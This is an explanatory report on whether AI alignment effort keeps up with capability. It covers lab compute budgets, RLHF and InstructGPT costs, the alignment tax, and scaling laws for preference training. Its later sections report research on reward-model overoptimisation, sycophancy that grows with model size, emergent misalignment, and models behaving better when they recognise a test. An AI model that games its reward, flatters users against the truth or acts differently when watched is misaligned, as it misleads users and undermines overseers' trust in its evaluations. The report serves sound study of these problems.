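# Scaling alignment alongside capability: whether the methods keep up, what laboratories spend, and how progress is compared

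## Training stages, compute and what counts as alignment effort

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as the people who build and use it intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other companies that develop the most capable language models do this work, but they put far more effort into making the same models more capable. That larger effort has grown fast. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's computing capacity rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. OpenAI has committed to spend roughly three times as much on computing in 2026 as it did in 2025.

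When a laboratory spends several times more on its next model, the effort it puts into making that model behave as intended could grow in proportion. It could also stay about the same, since the laboratory can reuse data and code from the previous model. Or the methods might work better on larger models, in which case a shrinking share of the budget could still be enough.

Outsiders can rarely tell which of these is happening. In late November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. That figure combines four kinds of work, and it can't be converted into a share of the technical staff without the total.

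"Keeping up" is also somewhat ambiguous. Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argues in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. (The graphs show his intuitions, not data.) On his view, evidence that alignment improves with scale would not be enough to show that it is keeping up.

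### How developers train a model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. Training sets these numbers in two broad stages.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text and code. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, treats this as the stage that creates the model's abilities, which later stages mostly draw out. After pretraining alone, a model is awkward to use because it continues text and has no particular tendency to help the user.

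Post-training covers everything after that. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, describes the usual sequence for an assistant. Staff collect prompts, and people write good answers to them. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate those answers. People then compare several of the model's own answers and mark which is better, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. In the reinforcement learning step, the main model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. This use of human comparisons is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human evaluators then check the result. Developers also run reinforcement learning with automatic scores, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs the model's code against tests.

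### FLOP, loss and the scaling law

The unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses the standard estimate

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. An invented model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For scale, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Reinforcement learning fits the formula less neatly, because the model must first generate the answers on which it then trains.

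Pretraining loss measures how well the first stage went. The developer holds back some text, runs the model over it, and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that came next. The loss is the average of −log p. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 (in natural logarithms), and a model that was certain and right every time would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, or 2 in the first example, so "log-perplexity" and "loss" mean the same thing. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their loss curves in late 2026, during an argument about limits on scaling. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The loss describes the pretrained model and does not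 directly measure whether the finished assistant is honest.

A scaling law ties loss to compute. The textbook form, as in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

L∞ is a floor on the loss, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs. The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable, even to an ideal model. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) calls the floor the irreducible loss and the rest the reducible loss. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the reducible loss falls in a nearly straight line as compute grows.

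Loss falls slowly as compute increases. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which fitted a curve with no floor on the loss, put the exponent for compute at about 0.054. At that rate, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 12%, and halving the loss would take roughly 375,000 times the compute. Small differences in loss can therefore reflect very large differences in spending on compute.

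A refinement separates model size from data. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) gives it as

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

with E as the floor. The experiments behind this form found that the best model size and the best amount of data each grow roughly as the square root of compute. A laboratory with four times the compute should train a model about twice as large on about twice as much text.

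These scaling laws are empirical. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reported that its equations contradict one another far beyond the model sizes it tested, so they must break down somewhere. Still, a developer can forecast part of the return on pretraining before paying for it. An equally regular law for alignment would answer much of the question of whether alignment methods keep up with capability, and researchers have looked for one.

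### Three outlays under one name

"Alignment effort" can mean three different kinds of spending, and they grow for different reasons.

Alignment training is the work on one particular model, such as its RLHF run. Leike wrote that most of the cost of developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following version of GPT-3, did not depend on the model's size, and that a model ten times larger or smaller would have needed similar effort. He was counting code, researchers' time and paid human labellers as well as compute. The compute for each training step does rise with the number of parameters. Leike added that in practice an expensive model nonetheless justifies a bigger alignment team.

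Alignment research is the staff and experimental compute used to find better methods. Management decides its size, and many of its experiments never involve a released model. Leike would count it separately, because a solution that worked at any scale would only need to be found once, and today's models could be more aligned without it.

Monitoring and safeguards are a running cost. A second model might read what the first one writes and does, and flag anything suspicious, for as long as the first is in use. The cost grows with use, so it can rise steeply even in a year when the laboratory trains nothing new. Barak lists monitoring, along with honesty and following users' intent, among the things developers must learn to use compute to achieve.

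The employees Anthropic transferred do work that falls under at least two of these headings. Some do security work that protects model weights from theft, which is not alignment in any of the three senses.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is a separate idea, and refers to what a developer gives up for alignment. The earliest use recorded in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* is from an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the notion to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is simply competent, which he described as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Yudkowsky's version, in *aligning adds time*, measures the tax in time. It proposes that a careful project will need at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, than a project that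 cuts every corner but has the same ideas and similar computing resources. The careful project would therefore take at least three years if the reckless one took two, and at least eight if it took six.

markovial and Dakara, in the Alignment Forum's entry on the term, mark the two ends of the range. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With a maximal tax, alignment destroys all the performance, and the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. They also report Christiano's two ways of dealing with whatever lies between: companies and governments can be willing to pay, or researchers can bring the price down.

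Leike divided the tax into performance, development and time to deployment. He proposed to express lost performance as extra compute. If the aligned model matches the unaligned one only by writing two answers each time and keeping the better, its compute per question doubles and the tax is 100%. (He puts the tax at 40% in his next example, four answers on a tenth of all tasks, but by his own definition it is 30%.) The performance tax can be negative, because alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores. His "pretty rough" guess for development was that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. The whole post-training sequence took about nine months for GPT-3, and later about three, once the team could reuse data and code.

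Only the development tax overlaps with alignment effort when effort is measured as spending. A laboratory can spend heavily on alignment without losing performance, or spend almost nothing and release a model that performs worse because it refuses reasonable requests. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch easily.

### How the share moves with the denominator

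A hypothetical budget shows how widely honest estimates of alignment effort can differ. A laboratory has 100 units of compute. It uses 40 to serve customers, 45 for experiments and 15 for the final training run of its new model. (This split is plausible, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's compute went about equally to research and to serving users in 2025.) Alignment training uses 0.3 of the 15 units in the final run, and alignment research uses 3 of the 45 units for experiments. The laboratory also monitors 30 units' worth of its models' work, which adds 20% to the compute that work requires.

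| Spending | Units | Share of its own category | Relative to the 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | 0.3 | 2% of the final run | 0.3% |
| Alignment experiments | 3 | 6.7% of experiments | 3% |
| Monitoring | 6 | 20% of the work watched | 6%, on top of the 100 |

A critic could truthfully say that this laboratory uses 0.3% of its compute to align its new model, while the laboratory's press office could truthfully say that alignment and monitoring together use nearly 9% (9.3 of 106 units).

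Growth also makes these figures easy to misread. If the next final run takes 60 units, four times as many as before, and alignment training doubles to 0.6, its share of the run halves to 1%. Whether that counts as falling behind depends on how much alignment the model needs, which budgets don't show.

Leike similarly noted that if alignment work would account for 1% of a new system's development cost, a 1,000% tax on that work would bring its total to only 11%.

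### Why the boundary is disputed

Every figure in the table depends on deciding which units of compute count as alignment, and reinforcement learning makes this hard. Kaplan describes it as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. For example, a task might require the model to repair a program and withhold the reward if it tampers with the tests. Training on that task makes the model a better programmer and less deceptive, using the same FLOP. If all the reinforcement learning in the invented final run came to 3 units, counting the whole stage as alignment would give 20% of the run, while counting only the part with no other purpose would give the 2% in the table.

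Commercial motives do not separate alignment work from capability work either. According to Leike, most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size, so a company with no interest in safety would still have paid for much of that training. A strict count might include only the work that the company would not have done for the sake of the product. That is probably the fairest test of commitment, but nobody outside the company can check what it would have done for the product alone.

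Both pretraining and post-training can include work on capability and alignment. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Mathur reports that Anthropic is reworking both its pretraining data and its reinforcement learning tasks to improve alignment. That work would count as capability spending in most budgets.

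### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Controlled experiments come closest to showing cause and effect. A researcher can apply one alignment method to models of several sizes, or train the same model more, and measure what changes. These experiments are less realistic, though, because few researchers can afford to repeat them at the size of the largest commercial models.

Accounts of compute, staff and publications record what laboratories put in but give little evidence of what they achieved. Company pledges show intentions, and become informative once later reporting shows whether the company kept them. Scores for released models cover the systems people use, but each model differs from its predecessor in many ways at once, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Proposals to make further scaling conditional on safety show which measurements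 laboratories would accept as a limit on themselves, but are not evidence that the alignment methods work.

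## Experiments on preference training, its gains with model size and its cost in compute

Preference training is a good place to look for a scaling law of alignment, because researchers have run much the same procedure on models that differ in size by a factor of thousands. OpenAI has also published how much compute the procedure and pretraining each used for one well-known model.

### The procedure step by step

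*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors and took most of its prompts from customers who were trying earlier versions of the model.

Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts with written answers, called demonstrations, and produced the starting model for everything that followed.

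For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked four to nine answers from the model. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

The reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Training it on those pairs minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where y_w is the answer the contractor preferred and y_l is the other one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the reward model predicts that a contractor would prefer it 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%.

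The reinforcement learning step then raises the average of

$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy (the model in training) assigns to the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model assigned to it. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so if the policy is 100 times as likely as the starting model to write an answer, the penalty is 0.02 × log 100, or about 0.09 points.

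The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. It learned from answers much like those of the starting model, and its scores can be badly wrong for answers that look different. If a policy trains too hard against the reward model, its scores may keep rising while its answers get worse, a problem called overoptimisation.

### Ranking compared with imitation

Comparisons take more work to set up than demonstrations, so it matters whether they teach a model more. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested this at Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, using seven models that ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model to imitate the good example in every pair, and another to score the good example above the bad one.

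Learning from comparisons did much better than imitation on tasks with a scale of quality, such as choosing the better of two summaries or the more pleasant of two scenarios, and its lead often grew with model size. On tasks with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests or whether an act is morally acceptable, the two methods did about equally well at every size. Askell and colleagues find this difference fairly intuitive, since when examples vary in quality, imitation has to either throw away all but the best or learn from mediocre ones. Most of what people ask of an assistant is closer to summarising than to passing a test, so the result was encouraging for preference training.

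The same study also tested placing a fixed text in front of every conversation, which takes far less compute. The text contained 14 invented dialogues with a polite and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all. It made the small models worse at writing Python but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. It also reduced toxic output, and when the input was toxic, the reduction was greater in larger models. Without the text, larger models produced more toxic output than smaller ones. So at least one alignment method worked better on larger models with no extra training.

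In an experiment by Askell and colleagues, contractors chatted with pairs of models and chose the more helpful and honest reply. Their ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of model size up to 13 billion parameters, then hardly moved between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers did not believe the two largest models were equally good, and blamed the raters, who had simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly. Flat human ratings can therefore mean that raters have stopped noticing improvements.

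### A cost in small models and a gain in large ones

Askell and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran the full procedure, including reinforcement learning, on the same range of model sizes. Their crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In other conversations they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so that the reward model could learn to give such replies lower scores.

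Bai and colleagues then compared the models before and after preference training on seven benchmarks of language ability and knowledge. The small models lost accuracy, which they call a severe alignment tax. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher after training when questions came without worked examples, and about the same when questions came with a few. They add that studying only small models could lead to the wrong conclusion about large ones.

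Benchmarks like these measure whether training damaged a model's abilities, not whether the model behaves well. Some evidence on behaviour comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. Preference training helped the larger models on it, and the benefit grew with size. The reward models also predicted crowdworkers' choices more accurately as model size and the amount of data grew, with accuracy rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of each.

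Larger reward models were also harder to exploit. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores.

Some of the apparent penalty for small models may come from a mismatch with the reward model's training data rather than from their size. Nearly all the comparisons came from conversations with models of 52 billion parameters. Small models write quite different answers, so they were trained against a reward model that had learned from few answers like theirs. Bai and colleagues also found small models harder to train stably.

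In their worst mistakes, the reward models, with high confidence, scored a polished answer with subtle errors above an honest admission of ignorance.

### InstructGPT's results

Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of InstructGPT with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. In their best-known result, contractors preferred the smallest version's answers to those of the full GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

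The contractors were judging answers to requests from OpenAI's customers, and untuned GPT-3 often failed to treat these as requests at all, so their preference doesn't show that the small model had overtaken the large one in ability. The training also aimed mainly at helpfulness, which contractors were told to put above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced the training data. When a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 did. On TruthfulQA, the larger versions improved on GPT-3, but the smallest did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

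Preference training also lowered some benchmark scores. Ouyang and colleagues saw losses in reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), common-sense inference (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. To preserve what the model had already learned, they also trained it on text from GPT-3's original pretraining data between reinforcement learning updates. This reduced the losses on every benchmark and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though the reading comprehension and translation scores stayed below GPT-3's. A stronger drift penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading comprehension scores.

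Bai and colleagues reported no average loss in their large models without such mixing. The size of any loss probably depends on the training data and the choice of benchmarks as well as the number of parameters.

### What InstructGPT cost

Ouyang and colleagues report their compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

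| Training run (175 billion parameters) | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning, with pretraining mixed in | 60 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1.65% |
| Both alignment runs | 64.9 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 1.8% |

OpenAI probably used most of that 1.8% to reduce the alignment tax, the loss of abilities that preference training can cause. The reinforcement learning run used 256,000 answers and eight times as many pretraining examples, or about two million. If each pretraining example filled the model's 2,000-token window, the 6ND rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 4.1 billion, or about 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is around 50 of the run's 60 petaflop/s-days. This rough estimate leaves only about 10 for learning from preferences.

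The table covers only two successful runs. It omits reward model training, contractors' pay, researchers' salaries and trial runs. For example, the team tried five learning rates for supervised fine-tuning at the largest size, and five complete runs would have used 24.5 petaflop/s-days instead of 4.9. Ouyang and colleagues say that data collection and experimental runs together still cost only "a fraction" of what GPT-3 did, but they don't give the number. Leike, one of the project's two team leads, guessed 5–20% for the full development cost, which is three to eleven times the share in the table.

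Even at 20%, this training was well worth it for OpenAI, because it helped customers more than a hundredfold increase in model size had. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the time being, investing more in alignment would be more cost-effective than training larger models. They limited this claim to the kinds of request their customers sent.

### Diminishing returns

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI examined whether more preference training would bring further gains. They trained more than 20 models with between 9 and 200 billion parameters, varying each component of the training separately, and tested them mostly on mathematics, science questions and programming.

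Extra compute helped at first and then very little. A policy with 9 billion parameters averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks before reinforcement learning. Training with a reward model of the same size raised the average to 52.3 with four sampled answers per prompt and 53.0 with sixteen. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average was 53.5 with four answers and 53.6 with sixteen.

More prompts did not help much either. The reward kept rising throughout training, but on most reasoning tasks the benchmark scores rose quickly and then flattened. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that overall performance fell when the amount of newly collected training data was raised from 10% to 20% or 50%, and attributes this to a shortage of good prompts. The paper's method of selecting prompts did help, and a selection made with a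 small model also worked for a larger one.

In experiments by Hou and colleagues, the average gain from reinforcement learning shrank from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters, with the reward model fixed at 32 billion. A reward model may be too weak to train a policy six times its size, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the gains also shrank with a reward model of 200 billion parameters. Larger models also start with higher scores and have less room to improve.

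Bai and colleagues found that larger models benefited more, which seems to contradict this result, but the two studies made different comparisons. Bai and colleagues compared a tuned assistant with a raw pretrained model, while Hou and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions and measured how much reinforcement learning improved its reasoning scores. Neither study directly measured how alignment changes with model size.

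Hou and colleagues included one test of general preferences, the Chinese benchmark AlignBench with its reasoning questions removed. The smaller reward model produced better results on it than the larger one, and the score dropped significantly with sixteen answers per prompt. They suspect the larger reward model had learned the noise in people's judgements. This is only one benchmark, but it is the part of their study closest to alignment, and it showed the worst returns to scale.

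### How reinforcement learning became expensive

Since 2022, reinforcement learning has grown from a finishing step into a major use of compute, and most of the growth has gone to training for capability. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for several developers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of the pretraining compute and twice InstructGPT's share. OpenAI's reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and xAI's rose similarly from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

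If a laboratory began at R1-Zero's share and multiplied its reinforcement learning by ten while pretraining stayed the same, the total would come to 37.5% of pretraining. (This is only arithmetic, and no company has confirmed such a figure in these comparisons.)

Spending on that scale calls for forecasts like those that scaling laws give for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to develop one. They worked mainly with a model of 8 billion parameters and with mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They set aside 1,000 problems and regularly measured the share of attempts that the model got right. The results fitted the curve

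$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and R_C is the rate after training with compute C. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, the model has made 90% of its gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times, so more of the same training can add only the last 1%.

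In the largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Some of the levelling off is inevitable, since a success rate can't exceed 100%. Each fitted ceiling applies only to one model and one set of training data, and changes to the method can raise it. A fix to numerical precision in the model's last layer raised one ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and longer answers also raised the ceiling. A larger model, built from 16 expert networks, outperformed the small one using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

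A laboratory could try to fit the same kind of curve to preference training, but it would have to choose its measure carefully. A reward model is often wrong, whereas a program that checks a sum almost never is, and the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors. In the experiments by Hou and colleagues, a curve fitted to the reward would have shown steady progress after the benchmark scores had levelled off.

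### Whether preference training is still cheap

The InstructGPT figure suggests that alignment training takes almost no compute compared with pretraining. An exact repeat of the 2022 procedure on a larger model would probably take an even smaller share. Under the square-root rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, a model pretrained with 100 times GPT-3's compute would have roughly ten times as many parameters. Training it on the same prompts and answers would then take ten times as much compute, and the share would fall from 1.8% to about 0.18%.

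But laboratories now also train models to write long answers. OpenAI capped InstructGPT's answers at 1,000 tokens. In their standard setting, Khatri and colleagues allowed 12,288 tokens for reasoning and 2,048 for the solution, about 14 times as many in total, and they allowed far more in some runs. A developer that wants a model to behave well throughout long tasks presumably has to train it on long tasks. Answers 14 times as long would more than cancel the tenfold fall in the share of compute used to learn from preferences.

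Better hardware does not reduce the human labour in preference training, and comparing answers gets harder as the answers improve. When Bai and colleagues tested one reward model on three batches of data, each from better models than the last, its accuracy fell from 74% to 70% and then 67%. People also find the comparisons difficult. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. More careful judgements take more time or expertise, which a count of FLOP does not include.

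OpenAI's gains in 2022 were also fairly modest. Customers preferred the new model, and it made up facts about half as often. Ouyang and colleagues said that this approach does not directly address the problems that would arise only with systems more capable than people. The compute needed to make a chatbot follow instructions is a poor guide to how much it would take to make a highly capable system trustworthy.

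Preference training's share of compute may have been low partly because laboratories had no good way to use more. Hou and colleagues found that extra samples and prompts soon brought little further improvement, while reinforcement learning on checkable problems kept improving results over much longer runs. If that difference holds at the largest laboratories, they will put more of their compute into problems a program can mark. In the example above, where reinforcement learning grows to 37.5% of pretraining compute, preference training at InstructGPT's 1.8% would make up less than a twentieth of the reinforcement learning compute. That could happen even at a laboratory willing to fund more alignment training, if it had no reward signal good enough to make the extra compute worthwhile.

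## Experiments in which failures grow with model size or training pressure

Researchers at OpenAI have measured how quickly overoptimisation sets in when a developer trains harder against an imperfect reward model. Other teams have tested whether failures such as agreeing with whatever a user believes get worse as models grow.

"Worse" can mean that larger models fail more often, that a failure takes more work to remove, or that it does more harm when it happens. These don't always occur together. For example, a large model might flatter users more than a small one but still need only a few hundred training examples to stop.

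### A stand-in for the true reward

Measuring overoptimisation directly would mean paying people to rate a model's answers again at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided that expense by replacing the people with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They had it judge 100,000 pairs of answers and used those judgements to train smaller reward models, or proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

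They tried two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning (as in InstructGPT) and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to each prompt and the answer used is the one with the highest proxy score, so the policy never changes.

Both methods move the answers away from those of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far. It is the average of log(π/π₀) over the optimised answers, the same ratio that appears in InstructGPT's drift penalty. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

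$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Picking the best of 10 answers gives a KL divergence of 1.4, and picking the best of 1,000 gives 5.9. Gao and colleagues worked with the square root, d = √KL, and found that the true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The coefficient α describes how quickly optimisation raises the gold score, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors lower it again. Both coefficients differ between methods.

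Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be accurate very close to the starting model, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

### How much optimisation a reward model can take

With best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero:

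$$d^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^{*} = \frac{\alpha^{2}}{4\beta}.$$

At twice the distance to the peak, the whole gain has disappeared. Larger reward models have a smaller β, which makes the peak higher and moves it further out. Gao and colleagues plotted their coefficients without listing them, so the values here are invented. Both reward models have α = 1, with β = 0.25 for the small one and β = 0.20 for the larger one. Rewards are in standard deviations of the gold score.

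| Answers per prompt (n) | d | True reward, small reward model | True reward, larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 2.0 | 1.00 (peak) | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 0.94 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

With the larger reward model, a developer can usefully sample almost ten times as many answers per prompt, and the best achievable reward rises by a quarter. If the developer sampled ten times as many answers with the small reward model, the answers would get slightly worse. So a laboratory that uses more compute for alignment training can get worse results unless it also improves the reward model.

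For reinforcement learning, the reward peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues found that α hardly changed with the size of the reward model, so a larger reward model helps by lowering β. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the reward there from 1.36 to 1.79. These distances are not comparable with those in the table, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement.

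One example shows the decline for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with only 12 million parameters. Among 10 answers, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge". Among 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored nearly four times as high as the sponge and the gold model scored below average. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

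### Larger policies and more comparisons

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the reward model more quickly. If larger policies did, capability growth alone would make preference training less safe. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same. They tested only these two sizes, and they warned that their scaling laws may not hold once models are capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

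Overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these algorithms well when GPT-4's judgements are used in place of the true reward. Smaller models in that study relied more on simple features such as answer length.

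More comparisons help, but with steeply diminishing returns. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models of every size did barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) combines data and optimisation in one law, based on a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Performance grows roughly as

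$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. Once K passes the limit set by log M, further optimisation brings no benefit. Doubling that limit means squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. If people have to make the comparisons, a laboratory would soon find this unaffordable.

Developers can make better use of their comparisons by collecting them in rounds, so that each new reward model learns from the current policy's answers. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the true reward. They expect this gain to hold only up to some number of rounds, which they did not determine.

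In all these laws, success means agreement with the gold model. A human rater can also be wrong about what people want, and the gold-model design omits this source of error.

### Agreement with the user

The best-known evidence that larger models fail more often comes from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022), which tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In the tests, a person describes themselves and states an opinion, and the model then answers a question on that subject. According to the summary in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), sycophancy in these tests grew with model size up to 52 billion parameters, and RLHF did not reduce it and sometimes increased it.

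Wei and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found the same trend in another family of models. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% when PaLM grew from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% when it grew to 540 billion. Training the 8-billion-parameter model to follow instructions raised sycophancy by 26.0%. The models correctly rejected false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user endorsed them.

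Preference training can't be the whole cause, because the size trend also appears in models that have only been pretrained. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at working out which answer matches the user's opinion. This is arguably a skill in a model that has only learned to continue text, because someone who has just described themselves as a conservative will probably give conservative answers.

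In the preprint *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) ran tests from the same collection on pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models became more sycophantic as they grew, with the share of answers that matched the user's view rising from 61% to 96%, mostly because of political questions. They also became more truthful, with false answers on TruthfulQA falling from 53% to 12%. On the collection's questions about power, wealth, survival and accepting correction, the models gave risky answers 37% to 48% of the time, with no trend by size.

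### Narrow training with broad effects

Two studies from 2026 found that the same training did more damage to larger models. One of them, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, examines emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to write insecure code also starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Across 13 models, the effect grew with model size (correlation 0.67), though most of that correlation came from models with more than 200 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion, changed most, and the smallest models barely changed. One model with 20 billion parameters changed in the opposite direction.

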